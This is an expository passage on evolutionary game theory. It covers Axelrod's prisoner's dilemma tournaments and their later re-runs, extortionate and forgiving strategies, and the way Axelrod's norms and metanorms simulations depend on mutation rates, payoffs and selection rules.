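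Binmore accepted that Axelrod had inadvertently simulated a game with a fixed end, but replied that this need not overturn the results. None of the 63 programs tried to exploit the last round, and when the economist Bruce Linster reran the simulation with an infinitely repeated game, he got results close to Axelrod's. The reply is convincing for those 63 programs, but would not hold if mutation could create new ones. No game went beyond 308 moves, so a program that played tit for tat but always defected on move 308 would gain 2 points against tit for tat. Once such programs were common, programs that also defected on move 307 would score higher, and so on back to the start. Researchers can prevent this by drawing new game lengths at random throughout the simulation.

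Nachbar's own simulations kept the equilibria of the fixed-length game. *Twenty Years on* (Hoffmann, 2000) reports that they included games of two and six rounds, with agents that could remember the whole game, and that the populations ended in mutual defection. But Nachbar also found that partial cooperation could flourish for long periods before defectors wiped it out. A researcher who stopped such a simulation early might report stable cooperation even though theory rules it out.

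### Reciprocity in larger groups

The results above concern pairs. In 1988 the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson studied repeated interaction in larger groups and found that reciprocity evolves much less easily as groups grow. Part of the reason is that a member who punishes a defector by no longer cooperating also punishes everyone else in the group.

Suppose that in a simple public goods game, each member of a group can give up 1 point to produce 3 points, which the whole group divides equally. Groups form at random, and after each round the game continues with probability 0.9. Reciprocators contribute in the first round and continue only while everyone else does. If the whole population reciprocates, nobody gains by defecting, however large the groups are. But in a mixed population, a reciprocator does better than it would by defecting only if every other member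 of its group is also a reciprocator. For reciprocators to do better on average than constant defectors, they have to make up about 24 percent of the population when groups have four members, 70 percent when they have ten and 97 percent when they have a hundred.

More tolerance makes cooperation easier to start but also makes defection harder to deter. If nine members of a group of ten keep contributing despite one defector, the defector earns 2.7 points a round and the others earn 1.7 each. The defector would earn only 2 by contributing.

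*Four levers of reciprocity across human societies* holds that repeated interaction makes cooperation feasible at any scale. That is compatible with Boyd and Richerson's result, because an equilibrium can exist even if a population has little chance of reaching it. *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* uses this point against Binmore, arguing that the folk theorem's equilibria are dynamically unstable in games with several players. The problem is greatest when groups form at random and members can respond to a defector only by withdrawing their own cooperation. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) likewise noted that existing models made cooperation among non-relatives evolutionarily stable only in small groups. A simulation of pairs therefore cannot show that reciprocity would sustain cooperation in a village, let alone a large society.

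### Why no strategy is safe from replacement

A population that reaches a cooperative equilibrium may not stay there. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, any rare alternative does worse. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no pure strategy, meaning one that never chooses at random, meets this standard. A strategy can be in equilibrium with itself and still not be evolutionarily stable, because some alternatives do equally well.

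In a population of tit-for-tat players with a continuation probability of 0.9, agents that always cooperate earn the same 30 points per game as the tit-for-tat players, so selection does not remove them and their numbers can rise by chance. Constant defectors earn 14 points against tit for tat but 50 against unconditional cooperators. Once unconditional cooperators exceed four-ninths of the population, defectors earn more than everyone else and can spread.

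A more forgiving strategy can also outcompete tit for tat. Suppose a few agents play suspicious tit for tat, which defects first and then copies the other player's last move. Tit for tat alternates defections with them and earns about 23.7 points. Tit for two tats ignores the first defection, so both sides then cooperate and it earns 27. Since tit for tat and tit for two tats earn 30 points with themselves and with each other, this small advantage allows tit for two tats to spread.

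The result applies when the future matters enough, players make no mistakes, complexity doesn't reduce a strategy's payoff and any alternative strategy can appear. Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that a constant chance of error can make a pure strategy evolutionarily stable, but the strategy must be the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Errors matter because they expose differences between strategies. Tit for tat and unconditional cooperation, for example, behave alike with each other until a player defects by accident. Hoffmann notes that a penalty for complexity can also separate strategies that would otherwise earn the same payoff.

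In *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) simulated agents that could develop strategies of any length. The agents all began as constant defectors, and random mutations added, removed or changed parts of their programs. In one typical run, with 512 agents and a continuation probability of 0.75, the population moved repeatedly between cooperation and defection. A new strategy that was harmless by itself allowed a second one to spread that could not have spread alone. This happened in both directions. For example, suspicious tit for tat can drift into a population of defectors and give more cooperative strategies a partner that will return their cooperation. For such a simulation, how much of the time agents cooperate over a long run is more informative than what they are doing when it stops.

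### What simulation adds to the theory

Binmore complained that social scientists run complicated simulations to find equilibria that they could often compute directly. He argued that if a simulation converges, it can only converge on an equilibrium of the underlying game. His complaint is fair when the question is whether norm-free agents can cooperate. The thresholds of one-half and two-thirds already show that self-interest can sustain cooperation, and a simulation adds little to that.

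It is harder to predict from theory which equilibrium a population will reach. With only tit for tat and constant defection, the answer is easy to calculate. At a continuation probability of 0.9, if players meet at random and the more successful strategy spreads, tit for tat takes over if it starts above 1/17 of the population and dies out if it starts below. With dozens of strategies, or with mutation constantly producing new ones, the calculation becomes impractical. Axelrod agreed that simulation is second best when a proof is available, but defended using it in cases like these. Binmore himself credited Axelrod with drawing attention to evolution as a way of selecting among equilibria.

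Simulation can also show how long a population takes to settle and what it does on the way. Nachbar, for example, found long periods of temporary cooperation. Theory provides a check on the code. If a population settles on something that is not an equilibrium for the strategies available to it, the simulation probably contains an error or has not run long enough. García and van Veelen included this check in their analysis, using an algorithm that tests whether each strategy that becomes common is in equilibrium with itself.

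A few runs are rarely enough to establish which equilibrium a population will reach. Binmore and two colleagues ran half a million simulations of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can accept the proposal or reject it, leaving both with nothing. In a simplified version, small disturbances could change which equilibrium the population reached or greatly slow its progress. In the full game, even rounding affected the results, so they had to increase the precision of their calculations from ten decimal places to fifteen.

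## Choosing the opponents and the amount of error

A strategy's score depends on the opponents it meets. Suppose games are long and the pool contains only tit for tat and programs that cooperate at random half the time. With Axelrod's payoffs, tit for tat averages 3 points a round against its own kind and 2.25 against the random programs. Constant defection averages 1 point against tit for tat and 3 against the random programs, which do not respond to its defections. Tit for tat therefore outscores constant defection only if random programs make up less than 8/11 (about 73 percent) of the pool.

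### Entries written by people

The people who entered Axelrod's tournaments already knew about reciprocity, and those in the second also knew that tit for tat had won the first. Linster noted in *Evolutionary stability in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* that this knowledge may have biased the entries toward strategies of the same type. Knight and colleagues agree that many authors designed their programs to resemble tit for tat or to cooperate with it. On average, the programs cooperated in 75 percent of their moves.

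Norms can enter a norm-free simulation through the programs people submit as opponents. A reciprocating program written out of a belief in fair play raises other reciprocators' scores just as much as one written to win. Some authors did try to exploit the others, so not every program came from a belief in fair play. But nobody knows how the submitted programs compare with the strategies that agents without norms would have produced. In *Games between Programs*, Wolfram (2026) called it unscientific to look only at the programs people happened to submit.

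### Rerunning the second tournament

The code for the first tournament is lost. For the second, the University of Michigan still hosts the 63 Fortran programs, but the final code that ran the tournament has not survived. Knight and colleagues changed the programs just enough to run on modern computers and wrote an interface that calls them directly, so they did not have to reinterpret anyone's strategy. They repeated the tournament 25,000 times, using Axelrod's five game lengths.

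Tit for tat won about 63 percent of the repetitions. An entry by Otto Borufsen, third in the original ranking, won about 31 percent, so with different random numbers it might well have won in 1980. Borufsen's program plays much like tit for tat but tries to break out of mutual defection and alternating defections. Every 25 moves, it checks whether the other player seems random or very uncooperative, and if so it starts to defect.

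Forty of the 63 programs changed rank, most by one to three places. The original runner-up, by Danny Champion, fell the furthest, dropping to twelfth. Because of a bug, it did not reset its count of the other player's cooperative moves, so the count could carry over from one game to the next. Knight and colleagues fixed the bug before running the program, but they could not tell whether it had affected the original result, because Axelrod may have run each game separately.

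They then asked what would have happened if Axelrod had received more entries. They took 209 other strategies for the game from a software library and tried adding every combination of up to four of them.

| Strategies added | Tournaments | Won by tit for tat | Won by Borufsen's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 72% | 27% |
| 3 | about 1.5 million | 61% | 37% |
| 4 | about 77 million | 75% | 22% |

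Tit for tat is hard to displace here, but even with four additions, 63 of the 67 programs in the field are the original ones. When all 209 strategies joined, tit for tat did not reach the top sixteen, and the best of the original programs, Borufsen's entry, came sixteenth. Eleven of the top sixteen were strategies that researchers had trained by computer rather than written by hand. They cooperated with one another but seemed to exploit weaker programs, and the average rate of cooperation fell to 63 percent. This larger field isn't a neutral sample either, since it contains whatever strategies researchers chose to publish or train.

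### Starting from every simple strategy

A researcher can keep authors' ideas of fairness out of the pool of opponents by including every strategy up to a fixed level of complexity. Linster did this with two-state machines, which cooperate in one state and defect in the other. The other player's move each round determines whether the machine changes state. Tit for tat and permanent retaliation are both examples.

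There are 26 such strategies. One always cooperates. Any other that opens with cooperation can leave its first state in three ways (after the other player cooperates, defects, or does either), and for each of these, its second state can follow any of four rules. That makes 13 strategies that open with cooperation, and 13 more open with defection.

Binmore reports that when Linster started with equal shares of Axelrod's 63 programs, a mixture of strategies survived. Tit for tat was the most common, with a little more than one-sixth of the population. It had been the most common survivor in five of the six starting mixtures Axelrod tried, but when Linster explored starting mixtures systematically, it was the most common only about a quarter of the time. When Linster instead used all 26 two-state strategies, permanent retaliation took more than half of the population from a wide variety of starting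 mixtures.

Wolfram also ran a round robin of all two-state machines, although he counted only 22 distinct ones. Permanent retaliation had the highest average score and tit for tat came far down the ranking. The order was different in short games, and permanent retaliation took the lead only after 13 rounds.

Permanent retaliation did badly against the entries in Axelrod's tournaments, but it does better against a pool of all simple machines, because many of them respond to punishment poorly or not at all. One machine alternates between cooperation and defection whatever happens. Against it, tit for tat keeps copying the previous move and averages 2.5 points a round, while permanent retaliation soon defects every time and averages 3. Using this pool therefore removes support for forgiveness, one of the four properties that Axelrod thought explained tit for tat's success. Cooperation still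 has support, since two players who use permanent retaliation cooperate throughout.

### Strategies that try to exploit first

Axelrod also found that nice strategies, which never defect first, did well, but this result depends on the pool too. In a 1987 study he let strategies evolve through mutation and recombination, and in 11 of 40 runs, strategies that defected first were thriving at the end. He expected them to disappear once they had eliminated the players they exploited. But according to Binmore, the economist Daniel Probst later ran very large numbers of simulations for much longer and found that simple reciprocators such as tit for tat did well early on, while strategies that first try to exploit the other player prevailed in the long run.

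The simplest strategy of this kind is "tat for tit". It defects until the other player also defects, then cooperates until the other player defects again. Two tat-for-tit players defect in the first round and cooperate in every later one. Against an unconditional cooperator, tat for tit defects forever and earns 5 points a round. Biologists study almost the same rule, usually with a cooperative opening, under the name "win-stay, lose-shift". A player following it repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 points and changes it if it earned 1 or 0.

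Neither tit for tat nor tat for tit can easily displace the other. The table shows each strategy's expected total when the continuation probability is 0.9.

| | Against tit for tat | Against tat for tit |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 30 | 18.3 |
| **Tat for tit** | 21.8 | 28 |

With only these two strategies, tit for tat takes over if it starts with more than about 54 percent of the population, and tat for tit takes over otherwise. If mutation keeps 10 percent of the population as unconditional cooperators, tat for tit earns 50 points from each of them and tit for tat earns 30, so tit for tat needs about two-thirds of the remaining population to win. The researcher controls the supply of exploitable agents through the mutation rule, and that supply can determine which strategy wins.

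Theoretical work partly supports this. Binmore and Samuelson's *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata* showed that a population of only tat-for-tit players is viable under a modified definition of evolutionary stability. Schlag's *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata* (1993) assumed very patient players and a small cost for each state a machine uses. Under certain conditions on the payoffs and mutations, tat for tit and its close variants were the only strategies besides constant defection that could belong to a stable set. Probst's *Evolution, Automata and Repeated Games* (1992) assumed that the simplest mutants appear often, and found that only five types of three-state machine could survive. These machines take full advantage of the simple mutants but cooperate with each other. So populations that open with exploitation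 can still end up cooperating, though an agent that cannot defend itself does badly in them.

### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a more systematic form of exploitation. Their extortionate strategies remember only the last round and choose at random with fixed probabilities. Over a long game, such a strategy ensures that its gain above the 1 point for mutual defection is a fixed multiple of the other player's gain. To make it three times as large, a player can cooperate with these probabilities:

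- 11/13 after both cooperated
- 1/2 after it cooperated alone
- 7/26 after it defected alone
- 0 after both defected

Against a player who always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds on average. The cooperator earns 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91 points a round, and the extortioner earns about 3.73. Their gains above 1 point are 0.91 and 2.73. If the other player always defects instead, both soon earn 1 point a round. Full cooperation is therefore the victim's best reply, and a longer memory doesn't help. A player who keeps adjusting its strategy to raise its own score will tend to move toward full cooperation.

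Extortion works because the victim cares only about its own score. Someone who resented the unequal division enough to give up 0.91 points a round would refuse to cooperate. A self-interested player might also refuse, but only in the hope that the extortioner would then offer better terms. Press and Dyson compared this to the ultimatum game and pointed out that refusing is futile if the extortioner will no longer change its strategy.

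Extortioners do much worse in evolving populations, where they play one another. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) showed that two extortioners earn only 1 point each per round. Adami and Hintze also tested a related strategy that holds every opponent to 2 points per round. It beat win-stay, lose-shift in every direct contest, by about 2.45 points to 2, but win-stay, lose-shift earned 3 points against itself and drove the other strategy to extinction. Such strategies could survive if they recognised one another and cooperated among themselves, though Adami and Hintze expected opposing strategies to evolve a way around this.

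In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), Stewart and Plotkin simulated populations of 100 that began with extortion and evolved toward generosity. They call a strategy generous if it either shares the full reward of mutual cooperation or earns less than its opponent. When they allowed every strategy that remembers one round, populations spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as expected by chance. Very small populations were an exception. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) likewise concluded that extortion cannot be the outcome of evolution, although it can help cooperation get started. Extortion does better when the two players come from separate populations, such as hosts and the organisms living inside them, because extortioners then never meet each other.

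Extortion can also succeed against people. In *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015) paired human subjects with computer players in long games, and the extortionate program outscored the generous one. A simulation would not show this advantage if every agent drew its opponents from its own population.

### Mistakes and how to repair them

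Players in Axelrod's original tournaments always made the move they intended and saw the other player's move correctly. If mistakes are possible and one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting from then on, as tit for tat and JOSS did after JOSS's first unprovoked defection. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

The table compares this with two other rules. The first player's move comes first, and the mistake occurs in round 1.

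| Round | Tit for tat | Contrite tit for tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DC | DC | DC |
| 2 | CD | CD | DD |
| 3 | DC | CC | CC |
| 4 | CD | CC | CC |

A second mistake may end the alternation between tit-for-tat players, but it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore cooperation. If random mistakes continue, however rarely, the pair spends about a quarter of a long enough game in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. Each player then averages 2.25 points per round, the same as two players who choose at random.

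Generosity repairs the damage by leaving some defections unanswered. If each player forgives a defection with probability 1/3, a mistake leads to two further defections on average before both cooperate again. More forgiveness would end the conflict sooner but would let opponents gain by defecting. Someone who defects once gains 2 points. If the generous player forgives with probability g and otherwise retaliates, the defector loses an average of 3(1 − g) points in the next round of a long game. Defecting therefore brings no net gain as long as g is at most 1/3. When Knight and colleagues added a small group of published strategies to Axelrod's second tournament, a strategy with this level of generosity came third, one place ahead of tit for tat.

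A contrite player who defects by mistake accepts the other player's retaliation without answering it, so cooperation resumes after one punishment. Contrition doesn't help when the other player mistakes cooperation for defection, because the player who is punished did not defect and so retaliates in turn.

A contrite program has to keep track of who is at fault, so it is hard to describe as an agent without norms. Sigmund, Boerlijst and Nowak suggested in *Automata and inner states for repeated games* (1998) that the repeated prisoner's dilemma could help explain how inner states such as contrition and outrage emerged, and they connected these states with an internalised sense of fairness. If selection for payoffs alone favours contrite programs, this is better evidence that self-interest can produce something like an internalised norm than that cooperation is possible without one.

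The amount of error can change who wins. Hoffmann reports that Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1 percent chance that players would misread a move, and tit for tat still won. Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1 percent chance that each move would be reversed. Average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent, and Borufsen's entry finished tenth, ahead of tit for tat. They cautioned that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since many entrants would have added ways to handle errors if they had known about them. Some of the original entries handled errors well anyway. In the field of 272 strategies, the best of them came fifth with 1 percent error and third with 5 percent.

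Error can also affect whether cooperation evolves. In simulations that Hoffmann reviewed, an error rate of 5 percent reduced cooperation among reciprocators without producing defectors, and the result was much the same at 12.5 percent in another study. By contrast, in *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies* (2010), populations evolved toward cooperation when players could predict each other well enough and toward defection when they could not. A researcher should therefore try several error rates and test mistaken moves and mistaken perceptions separately.

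### What each kind of pool can support

Hoffmann's 2000 review examined seven of Axelrod's assumptions: how agents represent strategies, which strategies are present at the start, who meets whom, how strategies spread, the payoffs, the amount of repetition and the amount of error. Cooperation evolved under many variations of these assumptions, but defection could also evolve. When cooperation evolved, it was usually through some form of conditional cooperation, though not always tit for tat.

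The rules for pairing agents can affect the results as much as the choice of opponents. In an elimination contest, where the loser of each game drops out, tit for tat is at a disadvantage because it never outscores its opponent. Cooperation does better when agents can refuse to play with defectors, or when they imitate successful neighbours and so form clusters of cooperators.

A pool of invited entries can show how a strategy performs against rules that people think of. This suits Axelrod's original aim of giving practical advice, because anyone who takes the advice will be playing against people. Cooperation in such a pool is weak evidence that it can arise without norms, since the entrants may have built reciprocity into their strategies.

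When a simulation includes every strategy up to a given complexity, no author's sense of fairness affects the selection. If conditional cooperation still succeeds, as it did in Linster's runs, its success doesn't depend on sympathetic entrants. But the researcher still has to choose the limit on complexity, which greatly changes the number of strategies. Wolfram counted 22 machines with two states and 956 with three. Giving each machine an equal share of the starting population is also an assumption. It fills the population with strategies that few people would use, which favours whatever exploits them.

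Open-ended mutation can test whether cooperation emerges in a population that本 starts without it. Hoffmann cites two studies, one of them his own, in which cooperation evolved in populations that began with defectors. Of the three, this is the best evidence that norm-free agents can reach cooperation without a researcher introducing it. Whether they do depends on which mutants can appear and how often, as Probst's results show. Linster pointed out that it isn't clear what a reasonable mutant of one of Axelrod's entries would look like, whereas a two-state machine has only a few parts that can change.

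## Adding punishment: Axelrod's norms game and its re-runs

A group member who responds to a defection by defecting also hurts those who cooperated. People can instead scold, fine or avoid only the person who broke the rule. Axelrod gave agents this option in his 1986 norms game. Each agent's score still counts only its own points, and punishing lowers that score.

### The rules of the norms game

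The population has 20 agents, and in each generation every agent gets four chances to defect, for example by cheating on an exam. Each chance comes with a known probability, S, that any given other agent will see the defection. The program draws S at random between 0 and 1 each time. Scores change as follows:

| Event | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| An agent defects | +3 for the defector, −1 for each of the other 19 |
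| Another agent punishes the defector | −9 for the defector, −2 for the punisher |

If the agent cooperates, nobody's score changes. Several agents can punish the same defection, and the defector loses 9 points each time.

An agent's strategy consists of two inherited traits, boldness and vengefulness. The agent defects whenever S is lower than its boldness, and its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it sees. Each trait has eight possible levels, from 0/7 to 7/7, so there are 64 strategies.

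Axelrod illustrated the scoring with an agent called Lee, whose boldness was 2/7 and vengefulness 4/7. Only one of Lee's four opportunities to defect had an S below 2/7, so Lee defected once and gained 3 points. One agent saw the defection and punished Lee, who lost 9 points. The other agents defected 36 times, and Lee lost 36 points as a result. Lee saw about half of those defections and punished nine of them, losing another 18 points. The total was 3 − 9 − 36 − 18 = −60. If Lee had not punished anyone, Lee would have scored −42.

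The program then selects agents by score. An agent with an average score leaves one copy, an agent one standard deviation above the average leaves two, and an agent one standard deviation below leaves none. The program adjusts the number of copies to keep the population at 20. It stores each strategy as six binary digits and flips each digit with 1 percent probability, so each generation averages slightly more than one mutation. Axelrod thought it most natural to interpret this selection as imitation.

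### Why the norm collapses

Punishment deters defection well in this game. If each of the other 19 agents has a chance S of seeing a defection, and their average vengefulness is V, the defector can expect to lose 9 × 19 × S × V = 171SV points. When S is 0.1 and V is 0.5, a defector gains 3 points and loses about 8.6 on average. Bold agents therefore do badly at the start, when the average vengefulness is about 0.5.

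Punishers also do badly, because they lose 2 points each time and gain nothing in return. A person might accept that loss to discourage later defections, but these agents don't look ahead or remember who punished whom. If punishment makes defection rarer in later generations, everyone benefits equally, including agents that never punished. Social scientists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

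Axelrod ran the simulation five times, for 100 generations each. One run ended with moderate vengefulness and almost no boldness, which he counted as a partly established norm. Two ended with little of either trait, and two with high boldness and almost no vengefulness. To explain the differences, Axelrod looked at how the traits changed from one generation to the next across all five runs. Boldness fell first, because defectors were punished heavily. Vengefulness then declined, because punishing lowered the punisher's own score and brought no benefit in return. Once vengefulness had nearly disappeared, agents could defect safely and boldness rose again. Axelrod concluded that the five runs had stopped at different stages of the same process, which ends with the norm collapsing.

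The collapse is hard to reverse because a new punisher has to do all the enforcement alone. Suppose 19 agents always defect and never punish, and a mutant punishes every defection it sees. The others defect 76 times in a generation, and the mutant sees about half of these defections. It loses about 76 points by punishing them, while each defector loses only about 18. Selection removes the mutant, and the others keep defecting.

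Punishing can still give an agent an advantage in unusual cases, because selection depends on how agents score relative to one another. Galán and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, describe a population in which nobody punishes and only two agents defect. When every agent has had one chance to defect, the two defectors have 2 points each and everyone else has −2. If one defector always punished the other when it saw a defection, its expected score would be 1 and the other's −2.5. The punisher would then have the highest expected score, although it would have scored more by not punishing.

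### Punishing those who don't punish

Axelrod looked for something that would give agents a reason to punish, and found an example in the history of lynching. In Texas in 1930, a white mob burned down a courthouse to kill a Black prisoner inside. When one onlooker said it was a shame, someone knocked him down with a bottle. Axelrod used the term "metanorm" for a norm of punishing people who don't punish a violation.

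In the metanorms game, the other agents may punish an agent that sees a defection and lets it pass. They see this failure with the same probability, S, as they had of seeing the original defection. The punished agent loses 9 points, and the punisher loses 2. The same vengefulness trait determines how often an agent punishes both defectors and non-punishers.

When an agent sees a defection, there are 18 others who might catch it doing nothing, since the defector doesn't count. Its expected loss from letting the defection pass is

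9 × 18 × S × V = 162SV

while punishing costs 2 points. If average vengefulness is one-half, punishing is cheaper when S is above 2/81, or about 2.5 percent. Self-interest now gives agents a reason to enforce the norm. In all five of Axelrod's runs, vengefulness quickly rose to a very high level and boldness fell.

This calculation omits the points a vengeful agent loses by punishing non-punishers, an expected 36S(1 − V) for each defection it sees. With V at one-half, including this loss raises the required value of S from 2.5 to 3.2 percent. If V is below about 19 percent, an agent loses more points by being vengeful than it saves, even when every agent sees everything. This fits Axelrod's observation that the norm still collapses if the population starts with too little vengefulness.

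The incentive to punish also disappears when defections are very hard to see. Even if every other agent is fully vengeful, an agent that lets a defection pass expects to lose less than 2 points when S is below 1/81, or about 1.2 percent. Agents defect only when S is below their boldness, so as boldness falls, the only defections left are those that almost nobody sees, and an agent that ignores one of these is unlikely to be caught.

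### A thousand runs of a million generations

Galán and Izquierdo reimplemented both games from Axelrod's description and ran each 1,000 times, for up to a million generations. They confirmed his conclusion that the norm almost always collapses in the norms game. In the metanorms game, the norm was almost always established after 100 generations, as he had reported, but it usually collapsed later. They did not blame Axelrod for missing this, since nobody had enough computing power for such a test in 1986.

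Their mathematical analysis shows why the norm lasts for a while and then fails. If boldness and vengefulness can take any value between 0 and 1, the metanorms game has two stable states. In one, every agent always defects and nobody punishes. In the other, every agent punishes every defection it sees, and boldness is 4/169, or about 0.024.

The figure of 4/169 comes from comparing a defector's score with everyone else's. Defecting puts an agent 4 points ahead, because it gains 3 and the others lose 1 each. If everyone is fully vengeful, the defector loses an average of 171S from being punished, and each of the others loses an average of 2S from punishing it. The defector's lead therefore disappears when 169S = 4.

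At this point agents have only a slight incentive to punish. S averages about 1.6 percent across the defections an agent sees, so the agent loses about 2.6 points by letting one pass and 2 by punishing it. If boldness drops below about 1.9 percent, punishing loses more points than letting a defection pass. Less vengeful agents then gain an advantage, and as they spread, the penalty for not punishing falls further, until agents can defect safely.

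Chance also weakens the norm. The program's lowest level of boldness above zero is 1/7, so once a norm is established, most agents never defect. When nobody defects, every agent scores zero and selection favors none of them. Vengefulness can then drift up or down at random as some agents happen to leave more copies than others. If a bold mutant appears while vengefulness is low, it scores well and its descendants take over.

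Axelrod's claim that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough is true only in the short run. Mutation can turn any population into any other in a single generation, although most such changes are extremely unlikely. *Axelrod's metanorms models* explains that the share of time the simulation spends in each state over the long run therefore doesn't depend on where it started. Without mutation, the starting point would matter permanently, because a population in which every agent has the same strategy could never change.

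### Changing the details

Galán and Izquierdo next varied features of the metanorms game that Axelrod had set more or less arbitrarily.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate cut from 1 percent to 0.1 percent | The norm collapses much sooner and is less likely to recover |
| Payoffs for punishing non-punishers cut to a tenth | The norm collapses quickly and does not recover |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | The norm is established in almost every run |
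| Three other selection rules | The norm collapses more easily |

#### Mutation

A low mutation rate harms the norm because vengefulness has more time to drift between defections. Frequent mutation keeps producing a few bold agents, whose defections give the others something to punish, and selection then favours vengefulness again.

The effect changes direction, however. In *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 400,000 generations at a mutation rate of 0.1 percent, and 20 ended in collapse. At 0.01 percent, none did. In a separate set of longer runs, collapse was most common at around 0.5 percent, where eight out of ten runs collapsed. They don't explain the pattern. One possible reason is that in a population of 20, drift soon makes all the agents alike, and vengefulness then can't change until a new mutation appears.

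#### The penalty for not punishing

Axelrod's payoffs make punishment very severe. In one round, an agent can gain at most 3 points by defecting, but it can lose up to 171 for defecting and up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. Galán and Izquierdo thought it unrealistic to punish both offences equally. For example, people may complain to a colleague who is late for a meeting, but they rarely complain to everyone who let the lateness pass.

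They therefore cut the penalty for not punishing from 9 points to 0.9, and the points lost by imposing it from 2 to 0.2. The expected loss from letting a defection pass falls to 16.2SV, while punishing a defector still loses the punisher 2 points. Even with full vengefulness, punishing is worthwhile only if S is above 12 percent, and a population with little boldness rarely defects when S is that high. The state in which the norm is stable therefore disappears. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues considered this result unsurprising, since agents could now lose more by enforcing the norm than by ignoring violations.

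#### The gain from defecting

Surprisingly, a larger reward for defecting protects the norm. When the reward is 10, the stable level of boldness rises from 4/169 to 11/169 (about 6.5 percent). Agents then defect in situations where others are more likely to see them. An agent that leaves such a defection unpunished can expect to lose about 7 points, up from 2.6, so agents have a much stronger incentive to punish. Galán and Izquierdo suggested that metanorms may work best for norms that people are often tempted to break. Making punishment less severe had a similar effect, for the same reason.

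#### The selection rule

The three other selection rules also favour agents with higher scores, so each is a reasonable way to implement Axelrod's idea. A random tournament picks two agents at a time and copies the one with the higher score. A roulette wheel copies agents with a probability proportional to how far they score above the lowest scorer. The third rule makes two copies of every agent that scores at or above the average and removes the rest. All three involve more chance than Axelrod's rule, so vengefulness drifts further. With the random tournament, the populations collapsed quickly and were almost always in a collapsed state after that.

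The treatment of ties can also change the result. Axelrod didn't specify what happens when all agents have the same score, which is common once nobody defects. Galán and Izquierdo copied every agent twice and then removed half of the copies at random. In an example from Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, this rule lowered average vengefulness from 0.71 to 0.55 in one generation, although nobody had defected. When Mahmoud and colleagues instead copied each tied agent once, 128 of 1,000 runs ended in collapse after a million generations, compared with nearly 70 percent under Galán and Izquierdo's rule.

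The finding that metanorms usually fail in the long run therefore also depends on a programming choice. In both versions an established norm can collapse, but how often it does depends on how the program is written, so the frequency isn't an estimate for real societies.

### Does the model assume the norm it explains?

Metanorms seem to solve the free-rider problem by moving it up a level. Agents punish defectors to avoid being punished themselves, but nobody is punished for failing to punish the non-punishers. An agent that punishes them loses 2 points and gets nothing in return, so it is unclear why any would.

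Axelrod's agents punish non-punishers because the same trait also governs whether they punish defectors. Selection favours punishing defectors because it protects the agent, and punishing non-punishers comes with it. Axelrod called this link a critical assumption. Without it, he expected agents to stop punishing non-punishers first, and then to stop punishing defectors once it was safe to do so. He guessed that people who are angry about a violation also tend to be angry at those who tolerate it, but he described the role of metanorms (norms of punishing non-punishers) as speculative.

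The link builds part of a norm into the agents. Selection can still remove vengefulness, but agents that punish defectors must also treat tolerating defection as an offence. Even in a final encounter that could not affect any later payoff, a vengeful agent would lower its own payoff to punish a stranger for failing to punish someone else. *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) describes metanorms as turning punishment from an option into a duty. Axelrod's result is best read as a conditional claim that self-interest can keep the rest of the norm in place for some time if people's anger at violators extends to those who tolerate violations.

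Later studies disagree about whether the tendency to punish non-punishers must be linked to ordinary vengefulness. Galán and Izquierdo thought a norm was unlikely to last without this link, because agents that obeyed the norm but left enforcement to others would gain an advantage. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* similarly found that the tendency to punish non-punishers falls to a minimum without the link.

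Prietula and Conway (2009), in *The evolution of metanorms*, found the opposite. They gave agents separate traits for punishing defectors and for punishing non-punishers, and ran the simulation 100 times for 1,000 generations. The norm emerged just as well as before, with no significant difference in boldness, vengefulness or the number of defections. Agents' tendency to punish non-punishers ended about 40 percent lower than their tendency to punish defectors. Prietula and Conway concluded that the two tendencies don't need to be linked and that separating them makes enforcement more efficient.

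Prietula and Conway's result shows that the norm can arise without the link, but not that it would last. In Galán and Izquierdo's runs, populations often kept the norm for far more than 1,000 generations before it collapsed, even with the link. Prietula and Conway also let successful agents exchange traits, which Axelrod's program did not do, so separating the traits was not their only change.

The 40 percent difference may arise because selection stops acting on the tendency to punish non-punishers. When everyone punishes defectors, there are no non-punishers left, so the tendency doesn't affect an agent's score, and random mutation pushes its average toward one-half. If ordinary vengefulness is close to its maximum, one-half is roughly 40 to 50 percent lower. If this explanation is right, agents would keep the trait only because they rarely had to use it. A longer run could test whether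 the norm survives when defectors and non-punishers reappear.

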